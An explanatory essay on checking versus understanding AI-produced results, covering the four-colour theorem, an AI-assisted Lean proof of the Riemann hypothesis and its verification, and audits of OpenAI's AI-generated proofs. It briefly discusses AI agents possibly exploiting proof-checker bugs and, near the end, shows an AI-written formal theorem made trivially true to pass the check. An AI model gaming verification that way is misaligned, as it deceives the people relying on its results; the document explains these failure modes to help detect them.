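# Checking and understanding scientific results produced by AI

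## What it means to check and to understand a result

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many kinds of scientific results, including proofs of theorems, predicted shapes of proteins, hypotheses about disease, recipes for new materials, designs for instruments, and weather forecasts. Scientists have to decide which to accept, and they can often establish that a result is correct without learning why. Checking a result is therefore a separate task from understanding it, and the two involve different methods.

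Most of the systems involved are neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, often billions. A training procedure, not a person, sets these numbers, changing them little by little until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. With further training, it can answer questions, write computer code and set out arguments. An agent is a language model that is given a goal and some tools, such as a search engine or a laboratory robot, and then carries out many steps by itself.

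### Verification, validation and understanding

Verification is checking that a result follows from its stated premises, data and procedure. Validation is checking that it holds in the world, usually by observation or experiment. Understanding is people's ability to explain why a result holds, say when it would fail, and apply the same reasoning to a new problem.

Water boils at about 90 °C in a hut 3,000 metres up a mountain. A hiker can calculate this from a formula that links the boiling point to air pressure. Checking the arithmetic verifies the answer, and putting a thermometer in the kettle validates it. If the hiker uses the air pressure at sea level by mistake, an answer of 100 °C can pass verification because the arithmetic is correct, but the thermometer will still read 90 °C. Another hiker knows only a rule of thumb that the boiling point drops one degree for every 300 metres.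 The rule has worked in every hut so far, which is an informal kind of validation, but this hiker doesn't know how a pressure cooker would change the boiling point. A physicist knows that water boils when the pressure of its vapour matches the pressure around it, so thin air lowers the boiling point and a sealed pot raises it. Even with this understanding, the physicist could still make a subtraction error and answer 80 °C.

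*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and that they still prescribe lithium without one, because clinical trials were enough to justify using both. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" once methods that the scientific community accepts, including trials as well as proofs, have confirmed it. They call it "understood" only when members of that community can also explain, defend and contest it. They would let people use a treatment that is verified but not yet understood, provided it is labelled as such, while researchers work on the explanation.

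### When checking is cheaper than finding

A person looking by hand for two whole numbers that multiply to 2,021 would try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would succeed on the fourteenth try, with 43. Someone given the answer only has to multiply 43 by 47 to check it. A number with two more digits takes roughly ten times as many trial divisions to factor, but only a slightly longer multiplication to check. For problems like this, it hardly matters who or what proposed the answer, or how often that source has been wrong before, because the multiplication shows whether the answer is right.

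Many claims have no such short check, and a "no" can take far longer to check than a "yes" to the same question. Mathematicians once asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² (3, 4 and 5, for instance) all get the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a laptop can check a proposed colouring in moments. It is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825, and to prove that, a computer had to rule out every possible colouring. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that the file recording this 2016 proof takes up about 200 terabytes and that a modern computing cluster needs about two days to go through it.

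Long arguments also take more work to check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, fills a few hundred printed pages. The version that a computer can check in full has hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Yu and Jia estimate that a mathematician who read a thousand steps an hour would need centuries to finish. A computer needs far less time, so the proof can still be verified, but people have to leave the checking to a machine. Yu and Jia expect billions of such steps in a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries.

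When the check is an experiment, checking a result may be no easier than finding it. A language model can suggest a hundred candidate drugs in an afternoon. Somebody then has to make each compound, test it on living cells, wait, and repeat the trial, and faster computers do not make cells grow faster. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) consider this the defining tension of their field. They write in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a research roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, that "we can now generate candidate discoveries faster than we can verify them." In the cases they review where laboratory tests supported an AI system's hypothesis, people still carried out the physical experiments.

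### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had to decide what to do with a correct but unreadable argument decades before language models existed. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it 11 years later, as Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recounts.

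The later proofs still use Kempe's plan. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Leonhard Euler's formula, N − E + F = 2, relates its numbers of corners (N), borders (E) and regions (F). We can arrange for exactly three borders to meet at each corner. Then 3N = 2E, and the average number of sides per region is 2E/F = 6 − 12/F. Since this is less than six, at least one region has five sides or fewer. Erasing one of that region's borders gives a smaller map, which needs at most four colours. If the region has three neighbours, they use at most three of these colours and leave one free for the region, so the original map needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption. Kempe's argument works for regions with two, three or four sides. For five sides he had to swap colours along chains of neighbouring regions, and one swap can undo another.

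The repair replaces the troublesome five-sided region with a long list of larger patches, called configurations. A proof must then establish that every map contains at least one patch on the list, and that for each patch, a colouring of the reduced map always leads to a colouring of the whole map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken cut the list to 1,936 configurations and then to 1,482, and in 1976 they used computers at the University of Illinois to work through them. The work is laborious because a patch inside a ring of 14 regions has about 20 million cases, according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*.

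No person could survey the whole proof, and the first audiences did not like it. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, report Appel's recollection of a talk at Berkeley where the audience split by age: listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned the unease about the four-colour proof into an argument. He said that, on the traditional view, a proof is convincing, people can survey it (read through and check all of it), and they can write it in formal logic. The four-colour proof met the first and third conditions, he argued, but nobody could survey it. Mathematicians relied on a computer for the part they couldn't check, and they knew only from experience that the computer was reliable, much as a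 chemist knows that a balance is. He concluded that this was the first theorem people knew through experience (a posteriori) rather than through reasoning alone (a priori), and that the concept of proof would have to change to admit it.

Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Teller argued that if I cannot follow a good mathematician's argument, that gives me no reason to call it a different kind of argument, and the same goes for a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker granted that running a program involves experience but denied that this was new, since a long calculation on paper also depends on someone having done it carefully. Swart (1980) held that mathematical truths are a priori however people arrive at them, and proposed a new status between conjecture and theorem. Dag Prawitz later took a middle position, arguing that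 people do know the theorem only a posteriori, but that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a human mathematician's.

I find it hard to see—

a defender of Tymoczko might still say—how anyone can vouch for an argument without having been through all of it. Much depends on what "survey" means, and Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko used the word loosely. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. Local surveyability is the ability to check each step; global surveyability is the ability to grasp why the steps, taken together, are enough. People lack the local kind for the four-colour proof and have the global kind, because they know exactly why a complete list of reducible patches would prove the theorem. Kempe's proof had local surveyability to spare, and its readers missed the error for 11 years.

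In 1997 a team produced a simpler computer proof, with 633 configurations, and mathematicians accepted it at once. Gonthier was still dissatisfied, because running a program repeatedly on the same input does not expose a programmer's mistake. The remedy is a formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step against fixed logical rules. In 2000 Gonthier's group proved in this way that part of the 1997 program was correct, but then had to ask whether they had proved the right statement about it. This is a question of fidelity, which is whether the checked statement matches the scientific claim. They answered it by formalising the entire theorem, which they finished in 2005, so that people need to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it.

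Understanding has come more slowly. Thomas wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the result was "not yet fully understood". Gonthier's group found some new mathematics while formalising the proof, because they had to make every step explicit. This gave them insight into the proof's structure, but no short reason why four colours suffice. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) gave another computer proof. Its list of 8,202 configurations is longer, but many of the patches can be handled at the same time, which makes colouring a map much faster. The number of steps for n regions grows in proportion to n log n, compared with n² for the 1997 method. Carsten Thomassen, one of the team, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer.

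### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers call computations like Appel and Haken's epistemically opaque. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its output. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A colleague's program may be opaque to a person only until they read it. A simulation with trillions of steps remains opaque to every human being, even if a large team divides the work.

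A computation can be opaque for more than one reason. *Extending Ourselves*, a review of Humphreys's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions computations too fast for people to follow and computations with no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. Appel and Haken's readers could study the program and know what the machine was doing at any stage, so only the speed and volume of the computation kept them from following it. With a neural network, people can print out every trained number and still be unable to state the rule it uses to reach an answer.

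The output of an opaque process can still be easy to check. If a neural network proposed 43 and 47 as the factors of 2,021, a schoolchild could confirm the answer by multiplying them. Opacity is a bigger problem when the output is only a prediction, because there may be nothing to examine except the process and its past record. People still disagree about whether a good enough record can replace understanding, and the question matters most in practice in weather forecasting.

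### What counts as understanding

The philosopher Carl Hempel regarded understanding as a subjective, psychological by-product of research. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that understanding does matter to science, because scientists who had an oracle that made excellent predictions would use it a great deal and still not be satisfied. Going further requires a criterion for understanding that does not depend on how satisfied anyone feels.

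The best-known account of scientific understanding is the philosopher Henk de Regt's, which began with *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003). *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates its current form, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is free of contradiction. "Intelligible" means roughly that the theory has qualities that help these particular scientists to use it. As a test, a theory counts as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. The physicist in the mountain hut passes this test, needing only the idea of vapour pressure to tell which way a pressure cooker shifts the boiling point.

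The test is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, and de Regt and colleagues designed it for quantitative theories like those of physics. For mathematics, which fits less well, they point to the difference between a proof that shows only that a theorem is true and one that also shows why. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, raises the more worrying objection that a "just-so story", invented after the fact to suit the observations, seems able to pass the test. AI makes this objection more pressing because a language model can write a fluent explanation for almost anything. The obvious defence is to ask people to do something with the explanation that they could not do with a mere story, and four questions serve this purpose.

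1. Can people give the reasons for the result without the machine? Heidari and Mohseni would look for this where universities and journals already do, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers.
2. Can they predict what changes when conditions change? *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws this ability out of de Regt's account, as prediction of how a system would behave in counterfactual scenarios.
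3. Can they say where the result fails? Someone who cannot name a single circumstance that would break a claim is in a poor position to challenge it.
4. Can they reuse the idea on a new problem? For machine-made proofs, Heidari and Mohseni ask that mathematicians be able to reproduce the argument unaided and extend its methods.

The answers are usually a matter of degree, as the four-colour theorem illustrates. Mathematicians can explain without a computer why the list of configurations suffices, but not why every entry on it is reducible. They can predict what happens on a doughnut-shaped surface. The 2 in Euler's formula becomes 0, so the average number of sides rises to exactly six and a map no longer has to contain a region with five sides or fewer. Some maps there need seven colours. Mathematicians also know that the theorem fails for flat maps in which a country may consist of several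 separate pieces, and the team behind the 2026 proof is already trying its techniques on other surfaces. So people understand this theorem rather well, except for the part they gave to the machine. Heidari and Mohseni think the theorem won acceptance partly because people had designed the proof's overall strategy and could follow it, and they warn that a proof by AI may come with no strategy that any person understands.

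## The Riemann hypothesis, proved in 17 million lines of code

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a formal proof of about 17 million lines in the programming language Lean, but no paper that a mathematician could read. Within a day volunteers had checked the proof and found it correct, though nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from beginning to end. By contrast, Appel and Haken understood the plan of their proof of the four-colour theorem when they used a computer to check the cases.

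### What the hypothesis says

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in the count of primes up to x stays within roughly the square root of x, multiplied by a factor that grows very slowly. For a million, the square root is 1,000.

The zeta function links the Riemann hypothesis to the primes. For a number s greater than 1, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and Euler found that multiplying together the factors 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), one for each prime p, gives the same value. Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the factors produces each term of the sum once.

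In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied this function for complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1 and a is the "real part". Zeta equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros) and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part ½. Each of them adds a wave to the error in the count of primes, and the wave's height grows like xᵇ, where b is now the real part of the zero. These zeros come in pairs with real parts b and 1 − b, so the waves are smallest when every b is ½. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026).

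### What Alpöge published

Maier reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one). Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the archive is about seven times the size of Lean's main mathematics library and that only one file contains comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers.

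In a footnote Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that on 23 November he wrote on X that it had been a joke. He explained that Claude really had produced that many pages, but that nobody could have used them as a proof, and that their first theorem set out how real numbers compare in size. The Taiwanese Liberty Times (自由時報) article *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports that he apologised without withdrawing the result and accepted the criticism that the Lean code is full of redundant material.

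The announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which made some people suspicious. Alpöge said this cynical reading was false. His motives don't affect whether the theorem is true, since anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

A toy theorem is enough to show the parts of a Lean proof. This one states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

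```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The top line defines a whole number n as even if there exists (∃) a whole number k with n = 2k. The theorem's statement runs from its name to the second ":=", and everything after that is the proof. The proof takes numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b, and uses a + b as the number whose double is m + n. An automatic procedure called omega does the remaining arithmetic.

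Lean expands these few lines into a complete derivation and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each logical step. An invalid step would still have to pass the kernel's check, whether it came from a bug in the omega procedure, a careless student or an AI system.

The kernel accepts a few statements, called axioms, without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. One allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the other two concern when statements or objects count as equal. Authors can add their own axioms, and someone who added "the Riemann hypothesis is true" could then prove it in one line. A more innocent danger is the placeholder "sorry", which programmers write where they intend to supply a proof later. If the last line of the toy proof were "sorry", Lean would print a warning but treat the theorem as proved. It would also record the gap as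 an extra axiom, so anyone who asked for the list of axioms would see it.

Few people writing proofs in Lean start from nothing, because they can build on Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain together. It contains definitions and proofs from much of mathematics, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that later authors can reuse its lemmas indefinitely. Alpöge's archive proves the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote for Mathlib. They also built the library's zeta function, and they describe both in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

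The kernel can't detect a bad definition. Suppose the top line of the toy example had n = k instead of n = 2 * k. Every whole number would then count as even. The same proof would pass, and the theorem would still be called sum_of_evens, but it would no longer be about even numbers. Gonthier faced the same question of fidelity with the four-colour theorem.

### The checks, and what each could catch

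Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI system. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

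In practice, the first check was to compile the archive. Lean has to process every file in order and turn each proof into a derivation that the kernel accepts, so an invalid step or a missing file would stop it with an error. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files without an error on the day of the release. Dozens of others did the same. One group repeated the build in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and obtained exactly the same proof.

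Lean code can compile even if it contains a "sorry" or an invented axiom, so the next step was to list the axioms used. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. This ruled out a subtler trick, in which someone alters the library so that a familiar name means something easier to prove.

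The theorem could still have been about something other than the Riemann hypothesis, as in the toy example. To check, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statements with "sorry" in place of the proofs. They then used Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers launched in June 2026, and an independent program called con-leche to compare the file with what Alpöge had proved. Both programs confirmed that the archive proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, which they would not have done if the zeta function had been redefined.

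The kernel itself could still have a bug, in which case it might accept a false step and every check so far would still pass. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that this risk became less remote during 2026, because AI models got very good at finding bugs and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug to avoid doing a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who had just written con-leche, had not seen any agent try this unless asked to.

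The remedy is to run several kernels written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Volunteers exported the proof to a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, which also prevented any malicious code in the original from interfering with the check. A kernel called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 threads. It comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted every compiled file, though Sutherland had to raise its limit on the number of steps for five of them. Two older programs gave no verdict because they could not handle one construction in the proof, but no checker rejected it.

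In the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct, though some slow runs were still going. Lean's kernel had accepted every file individually. The statement also lists the kernel among the checkers that had passed the exported proof, but a day later Maier reported that this run was unfinished. Maier also reported that the main Comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, had not finished its kernel stages.

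A new proof soon made these runs less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, posted a rewrite of the whole development, about 76,000 lines long, which he had made with colleagues and Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Comparator's strictest mode finished on it the next day after five hours, and that all six kernels accepted it, including both versions of Lean's own. Sutherland got the same result on two machines.

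These runs concern only the shorter proof. Its five statements are worded the same as the originals, but it uses a different version of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally proved that the two versions' definitions are equivalent. This makes little difference for the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, since either proof would be enough alone.

### Why people still have to read the statement

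The tools established that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A person has to check that by comparing the code with what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, though there is not much to read. Under Mathlib's statement, every complex number s that meets the conditions below has real part ½.

| Condition in Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of the zeta function |
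| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further trivial zero |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1, where zeta has no value |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one by one. Without the middle one, the statement also covers the trivial zeros, such as −2, whose real part is not ½. The statement would then be false, and no sound checker would accept a proof of it.

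Removing the last condition is harmless, but only by luck. Mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give ζ(1) the value (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. If that value had been 0, the number 1 would have been a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Loeffler's first version lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

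A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a false statement can't be proved. Changing one letter in the middle condition, from ℕ (whole numbers) to ℂ (complex numbers), would make it trivially true. Every complex number s equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n, namely n = −s/2 − 1, so the condition would exclude every s and the "Riemann hypothesis" would apply to nothing. A student could prove it in a few lines, and every kernel would accept the proof.

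A sceptic who finds Lean's definition of the zeta function hard to judge can instead read Robin's inequality, which needs little beyond division and logarithms. The inequality is that the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · log log n for every whole number n above 5,040. Mathematicians have long known that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers derived the inequality by combining Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof of the connection, and by 22 November the result had passed a full Comparator run, Maier reports.

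#### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble zeta but give each term a weight from a repeating pattern. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, gives the sum 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, whose zeros govern how evenly the primes divide between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Mathematicians often use the same name for broader claims that include other families of L-functions, which the proof does not cover.

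The wording of these theorems deserves more suspicion than that of the classical one because it comes from the release itself, whereas experts had already examined Mathlib's definition. The formal statements restrict s to real parts strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows why "strictly" matters. Removing the even-numbered terms from zeta's sum multiplies the function by 1 − 2⁻ˢ, which is zero at infinitely many points with real part 0. These points would refute the statement if it allowed a real part of 0. The restriction is what mathematicians intend, and Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also explained why the formal statements correctly express the generalised hypothesis for these functions.

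### What mathematicians can explain so far

Alpöge describes his argument as descended from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis for finite number systems. That version requires showing that an equation does not have too many solutions. Stepanov built a polynomial that has every solution as a root repeated many times, just as (x − 3)² has the root 3 twice. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats. If each of N solutions is a root repeated m times, then N × m ≤ d, so N is at most d/m. For a given d, a larger m therefore gives a tighter bound on the number of solutions.

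Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root. Mathematicians detect a repeated root by differentiating, and it is unclear what differentiating the number 12 would mean. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate repetition with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift converts one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million.

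*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated atlas of the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts. The arithmetic part uses the theta lifts, among other tools, to show that certain sums over primes never rise much above √x in a long window, from some large number Y to Y^(3/2), and that such windows exist as far out as one likes. The analytic part shows that a zero with real part above ½ would eventually push the sums past that limit, so there are no such zeros. The last part uses reflection to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part below ½, since each would have a partner with real part above ½.

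People understand the analysis and the reflection well, and Lean has checked both separately, taking the bound on prime sums as an explicit assumption. The difficulty is all in the bound. Rubinstein spent the first days after the announcement writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The missing proofs are in the Lean archive, so they are not in doubt, but by then nobody had put them in a form that a number theorist could follow.

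The note itself gave little help. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. It was also hard to find the ideas in the code. Volunteers found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of it, and that most of the rest develops theories that Mathlib lacked. Jay reports that when they tried to delete unused code automatically, they could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau's rewritten second edition, which has about 300,000 lines, documentation and a reader's guide, is a more promising place to start.

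On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

The proof does much worse on the four tests of understanding than on correctness. People can explain why the analytic half holds without a machine, but not the arithmetic half. They can partly say what would change under other conditions. The analysis takes the bound as an assumption, so one can see what other L-functions would need before the same ending could work for them, and Alpöge expects to extend the method. A sharper test is whether people can say where the argument fails. Mathematicians have long known of a function, due to Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn, that shares zeta's reflection symmetry but has zeros off the line.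 It has no product over primes. Someone who understood Alpöge's proof could point to the exact step that breaks down for this function, which is presumably in the arithmetic that Rubinstein's guide leaves unproved. The last test is reuse, and the derivation of Robin's inequality used the theorem but none of the ideas behind it.

### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a derivation nobody can understand is not a proof in the full sense. Their view has considerable merit, because mathematicians read proofs to learn methods, see which assumptions matter, and find out what else might be true. A 17-million-line archive certifies the result but gives them almost none of this. On this view, Alpöge established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but a full proof has still to be written.

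Many mathematicians would say instead that the formal proof settles whether the result is true, and the explanation can follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities took this view when they certified the proof and looked forward to the work of explaining its ideas. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also took this view, regarding a Lean certificate as the strongest check available and expecting the ideas to take years to distil. Paul Teller had given Tymoczko a similar answer about the four-colour theorem.

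On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil had to add a warning because readers had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. Masullo's draft had the form that De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof, and its readers could learn from it, but other theorems shouldn't rely on it until someone repairs the problems. By contrast, a mathematician whose paper begins "assume the Riemann hypothesis" can now drop the assumption, relying on code that no one has read.

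Requiring proofs to be intelligible also has an awkward consequence. Sernau's group cut the argument from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, and others will probably shorten it further. If a derivation becomes a proof only when somebody understands it, then the Riemann hypothesis will someday acquire a proof without any change in the argument's logic. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this, since Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time, and proof could be relative in the same way. Yet it seems clearer to say that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof that mathematicians do not understand yet. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint still stands, because a correct proof can leave most of the mathematical work undone.

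An explanation may not follow the proof; the four-colour theorem still lacks a short one after fifty years. The prospects look better here because the archive consists mostly of recognisable theories, not an enormous list of cases. Alpöge himself thinks the proof ought to be short. According to 自由時報, he told followers on X that its present complications are groundwork for better definitions, and that number theory still lacks the right object, a counterpart for ordinary numbers of what geometers call first cohomology. To win the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, he will in any case need a qualifying publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by other mathematicians.

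## Hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results and who checked them

Volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because many people wanted to know whether it was right. Most of the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 attracted less interest. OpenAI published one notable result in May, ten in August, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, and several hundred more results in October. Outside mathematicians read the May result closely. When the October results appeared, more than half of the manuscripts had no formal proof, and nobody outside the company had confirmed that the formal proofs in the rest proved the right statements.

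### From nine mathematicians to a review by agents

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. More carefully chosen grids give slightly more, but Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, no arrangement could keep reaching n^(1+δ) pairs as n grows. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture on 20 May 2026 with an infinite family of arrangements.

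Nobody can confirm an infinite family by counting dots, so people had to read the proof. OpenAI also had reason to want outside confirmation. In October 2025 it had announced that a model had solved ten of Erdős's problems, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of them, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, nine mathematicians were involved this time, and Bloom put his name to a companion paper verifying the result. Reading the proof is the traditional way to check a theorem, and it also shows the checkers why the theorem is true.

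On 1 August OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, on subjects including sphere packing, error-correcting codes and quantum information. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model generated the arguments, staff helped write them up and formalise them in Lean, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness. An accompanying file names the twelve main Lean theorems and the axioms each one uses, so a mathematician who trusts Lean can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed". AI agents had reviewed the material, but peer review had not begun.

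*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews what people had checked by late August. The Sienickis examined 18 reports written for their own review project, each on one of the ten chapters, but did not rework the proofs themselves. None of the reports identifies a confirmed error that still stands in a main result.

The reports vary considerably in depth, and three chapters had only one report each. A reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, about 0.604, but did not rederive all the estimates leading to it. The audit's title also uses "human" broadly, since the project's rules allow an AI system to lead an assessment if a person checks it and takes responsibility for it.

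One reviewer reported an error in the chapter on quantum games but later had to withdraw the claim. The manuscript states a condition on the probability of losing a round, written as the probability of winning with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer's objection was reasonable but applied to a formula that was not in the manuscript.

The more lasting reservation is about the eighth chapter, which proves a bound on the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed for anyone to verify independently. Neither found a false step, and the theorem has a Lean proof, so the doubt is about the written argument rather than the bound itself.

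Later research supported some of the results better than the reports could. OpenAI's model had proved that a standard problem about finding the nearest point in a lattice is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of n^(1/400). A researcher named Song then proved the same for factors up to nearly n^(1/8). If the two papers define the problem in the same way, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, whether or not OpenAI's proof is correct. Zhou, a mathematician, independently refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, which OpenAI's fourth chapter also refutes. Zhou's result confirms that the conjecture is false, but it does not confirm OpenAI's full theorem, because Zhou gave one pair of counterexamples and OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family.

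### How a proved theorem can differ from the claimed one

Suppose an AI system writes a paper with the theorem that from any five whole numbers, one can pick three whose sum is divisible by 3. From 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, one can pick 1, 2 and 3. The system then produces a Lean version.

```
theorem three_of_five (a : Fin 5 → ℕ) :
    ∃ i j k, 3 ∣ a i + a j + a k :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, by omega⟩
```

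The second line states that the list has positions i, j and k whose numbers add up to a multiple of 3. Lean accepts a suspiciously short proof that uses the first number three times, since three times any number is a multiple of 3. The system left out the requirement that the three positions be different, so the formal theorem is true but trivial.

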